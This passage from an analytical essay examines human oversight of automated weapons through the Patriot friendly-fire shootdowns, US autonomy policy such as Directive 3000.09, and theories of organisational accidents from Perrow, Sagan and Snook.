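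Units could then acquire the separate training equipment, but the air defence community did little to follow up on deliberate practice, which the team considered the most important part of the reform. Hawley blames a preoccupation with technology, and in 2007 he had already described how habits, separate budgets and regulations at several levels of command obstructed changes to training. The need for instructors probably mattered too. A simulator is bought once, but deliberate practice takes expert instructors' time every year, and the Army's personnel system kept moving those instructors to other jobs.

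According to Hawley, much was still uncorrected in 2017. Training was not substantially longer than before, most of the changes were additions to old courses, and operators still left the job before they became truly proficient. These are one insider's judgements, but the testing office had reached similar conclusions about training and experience after its trial in 2012 and 2013.

Patriot's successor command system, the Integrated Battle Command System, could give crews the independent evidence they lacked in 2003. It combines data from several kinds of radar into a single air picture, and the Army approved it for full-rate production in 2023. A ghost caused by interference between two Patriot radars should not appear on a radar of another type. However, if the software merges the reports into one track with one label, the crew may not notice that the sensors disagreed. A good test would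 therefore include cases in which one sensor is wrong and count how often operators find out. In 2017 Hawley saw developers of Patriot's successors repeating the old pattern of doing most evaluation too late to change the design.

### Rules on human judgement

The main American policy on automated weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense first issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and reissued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

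CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the Defense Department's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons did not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it did. The 2023 version also permits weapons that select and engage targets on their own, subject to conditions.

Several of those conditions address problems that Patriot had in 2003:

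- **Displays** must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case seems to have been confused about exactly this.
- **Testing** must be realistic, and the services must test a weapon again after changing it.
- **Training and doctrine** must exist for each weapon.
- **Senior review** means that three top officials approve an autonomous weapon before development, and three do so again before fielding.

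The Pentagon exempts some defensive weapons from the senior review, though not from the other conditions. The exemption covers weapons that protect bases or crewed vehicles from time-critical or saturation attacks while an operator supervises. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit that description. The exemption is understandable, since such attacks are the best reason to automate, but it means the highest officials need not examine the kind of weapon involved in the 2003 shootdowns.

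"Appropriate" has no formal or agreed definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation. This is reasonable, because a crew may need to examine every suspicious track while friendly aircraft are returning, and almost none during a mass missile attack. But a standard this flexible is very hard to violate, so it gives little protection against a commander who has come to trust the machine.

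The wording may also have changed since. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by early September. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth about the risks a rapid update would pose to American troops and allies, and asked what would offset those risks if the Pentagon shortened testing. According to the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), he also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems.

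Members of Congress have also proposed changes. The House Armed Services Committee wanted the directive to cover mission planning, which could bring in software such as Maven, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Other provisions would write some of the testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents to Congress, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill did not explain what human judgement would involve. The Pentagon's leaders were moving in the opposite direction. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, which implied a reassessment of earlier restraints, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

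Rules also need staff to apply them. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the product after its release. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a non-binding memo. But without monitoring after release, staff would struggle to notice the kind of misclassification that Patriot's testers found.

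Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes requiring suppliers to document a system's known failure modes and suitable uses before they win a contract. The finding that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks would have belonged in such a document. The requirement would delay purchases, and the document would protect nobody if it stayed with the purchasing office, as Patriot's test reports largely did.

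International texts are broader still. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy by October 2024. They undertake to train the people who use or approve military AI, and this training should cover the system's limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Kahn and colleagues quote this clause alongside a provisional text of May 2025, in which a United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons calls for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The word "detect" is useful because a government cannot detect the bias without recording what its operators checked. But the declaration is not legally binding, and the group's text was a draft.

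President Trump and President Xi reportedly agreed to a weaker requirement when they met in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The requirement is also easy to meet, since humans were involved in both Patriot shootdowns.

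### Why requiring a human does not secure a check

Hawley writes that air and missile defence systems such as Patriot had operated for roughly 20 years under a legal requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Officials, developers and users said they met it even if this meant little more than having "a warm body" at the console. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army designed or used the systems.

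Human approval works as a check only if the operator is more likely to refuse a wrong recommendation than a right one. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 engagements, 20 of them wrong. The table compares three hypothetical operators, all of whom satisfy a rule that a human must approve every shot.

| Operator | Wrong shots stopped (of 20) | Right shots stopped (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 |
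| Refuses 5% at random, to seem careful | 1 | 49 |
| Looks at separate evidence that exposes 60% of the wrong recommendations and casts doubt on 2% of the right ones | 12 | About 20 |

An inspector who counts only refusals could judge the random refuser the most conscientious, with 50 refusals against the careful operator's 32. The careful operator stops far more mistakes and weakens the defence less, but still blocks 20 justified shots. In missile defence, blocking those shots could be worse than letting the 12 mistakes through, so even a real check is worth having only where its errors do less harm than the errors it prevents.

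To check an automated weapon's label for a target, an operator needs evidence that does not come from the label, time to read it and enough knowledge of the system to interpret it. The operator must also be free to refuse without expecting punishment for every delay. An approval button provides none of these conditions. Hawley calls reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. If he is right, an army that can't provide these conditions should limit where it uses the weapon rather than count the operator as a safeguard.

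A requirement for operator consent can also disappear without any change to the machine. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision to attack. If only the operating procedure imposes that step, a commander in a hurry could remove it.

### Can an organisation become reliable enough?

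There is an older dispute behind these remedies about whether good organisation can make dangerous technology safe. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that it cannot when a system has two properties. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another too quickly to leave time to recover. Perrow called serious accidents in such systems "normal" because he thought they were bound to happen sooner or later.

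Hawley applies the term to the Patriot shootdowns, and the F/A-18 case fits it well. Interference produced a false track, the batteries were in automatic mode, and an order to get ready became an order to fire. None of these alone would have killed the pilot. Commanders had added the launcher switch as a safeguard after the Tornado loss, and it became part of the next accident. Perrow's theory predicts more accidents like this from automated weapons, because each fix removes one path to disaster but sometimes opens another. It also suggests loosening the coupling wherever possible, for example by adding time before a strike on a building. But the theory does not predict how often accidents will happen, and one wrongful shot in 50 years of heavy use would be a very different problem from one a month.

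High-reliability theorists replied with the example of American aircraft carriers, whose flight operations Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Several people watch each landing, and even junior sailors can stop it if they see a danger. Crews train continually, partly because so many of them are new. This challenges the view that crew rotation must ruin performance, though newcomers on a carrier learn beside experienced people and practise the real task every day.

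For automated weapons, high-reliability theory predicts that units with these habits will make fewer wrongful shots than other units using the same machine. Hawley judged that Patriot units did not qualify as high-reliability organisations in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He also warned that several organisations that do qualify had to build separate subcultures, which often brought them into conflict with their parent services. A Patriot battalion would also get less feedback than a deck crew, which soon learns whether a landing went well. A battery may go years without firing and never discover which of its labels were wrong.

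Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near misses, even though the arsenal had money, strict discipline and no accidental detonation, which should have made it a strong case for high-reliability theory. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, for example, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came into view, and they did not realise they had confused the two until no explosion followed.

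Sagan was also sceptical of redundancy, or adding backups. Suppose that two independent radars each detect 99 per cent of missiles and falsely report 0.1 per cent of harmless tracks. If either radar can raise the alarm, the false alarm rate doubles to about 0.2 per cent. If both must agree, it falls to one in a million harmless tracks, but the pair misses about 2 per cent of missiles instead of 1 per cent. If the same interference affected both radars, the second arrangement would be much less safe than these figures suggest. Sagan also predicted that organisations will learn less from near misses than they should, because leaders protect their reputations and secrecy keeps critics out. The 2006 release request fits this prediction well.

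In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook explains how safety can decay even when nobody is hiding anything. He studied the 1994 shootdown of two Black Hawk helicopters by American F-15s over Iraq. Written orders kept aircraft out of the zone until fighters had swept it, but Army helicopters had come to enter earlier as a routine. The fighter pilots expected no friendly aircraft there. Snook calls the slow movement of local practice away from written procedure "practical drift". Each group's habits make sense to its own members, but they become dangerous when groups that have drifted apart suddenly depend on one another.

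Drift would threaten any rule that tells crews to verify a label. On most watches the check changes nothing, so skipping it saves effort and has no visible consequence. In an invented example where 5 per cent of the crews who still check stop each month, 54 per cent are still checking after a year and 29 per cent after two. A test held soon after training may therefore be a poor guide to a unit's behaviour two years later. Drift can also be useful. The standby practice that led to Weapon Safe persisted in some units because crews wanted a second look before firing.

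The four views lead to different expectations about what will happen after a unit adopts a new check.

| View | Expected course of events | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | The old error becomes rarer, but new combinations appear, some involving the check itself | Long, heavy use near friendly aircraft without a wrongful shot |
| High-reliability theorists | Errors keep falling if the unit keeps its experts and rewards people for reporting mistakes | Units with these habits do no better than others |
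| Sagan | The official record improves more than actual performance | Outside auditors find the same error rate as the unit reports |
| Snook | Errors fall, then return during quiet periods | Crews who do not know anyone is watching still check as often after two years |

Patriot errors persisted through several rounds of changes after 2003, which seems to favour the pessimists. But the Army never lengthened crews' time in post or adopted deliberate practice widely, so it has not really tried what the high-reliability theorists recommend. An army could compare the four views by giving several battalions the same software but different training and posting rules, then testing them all without warning over several years.
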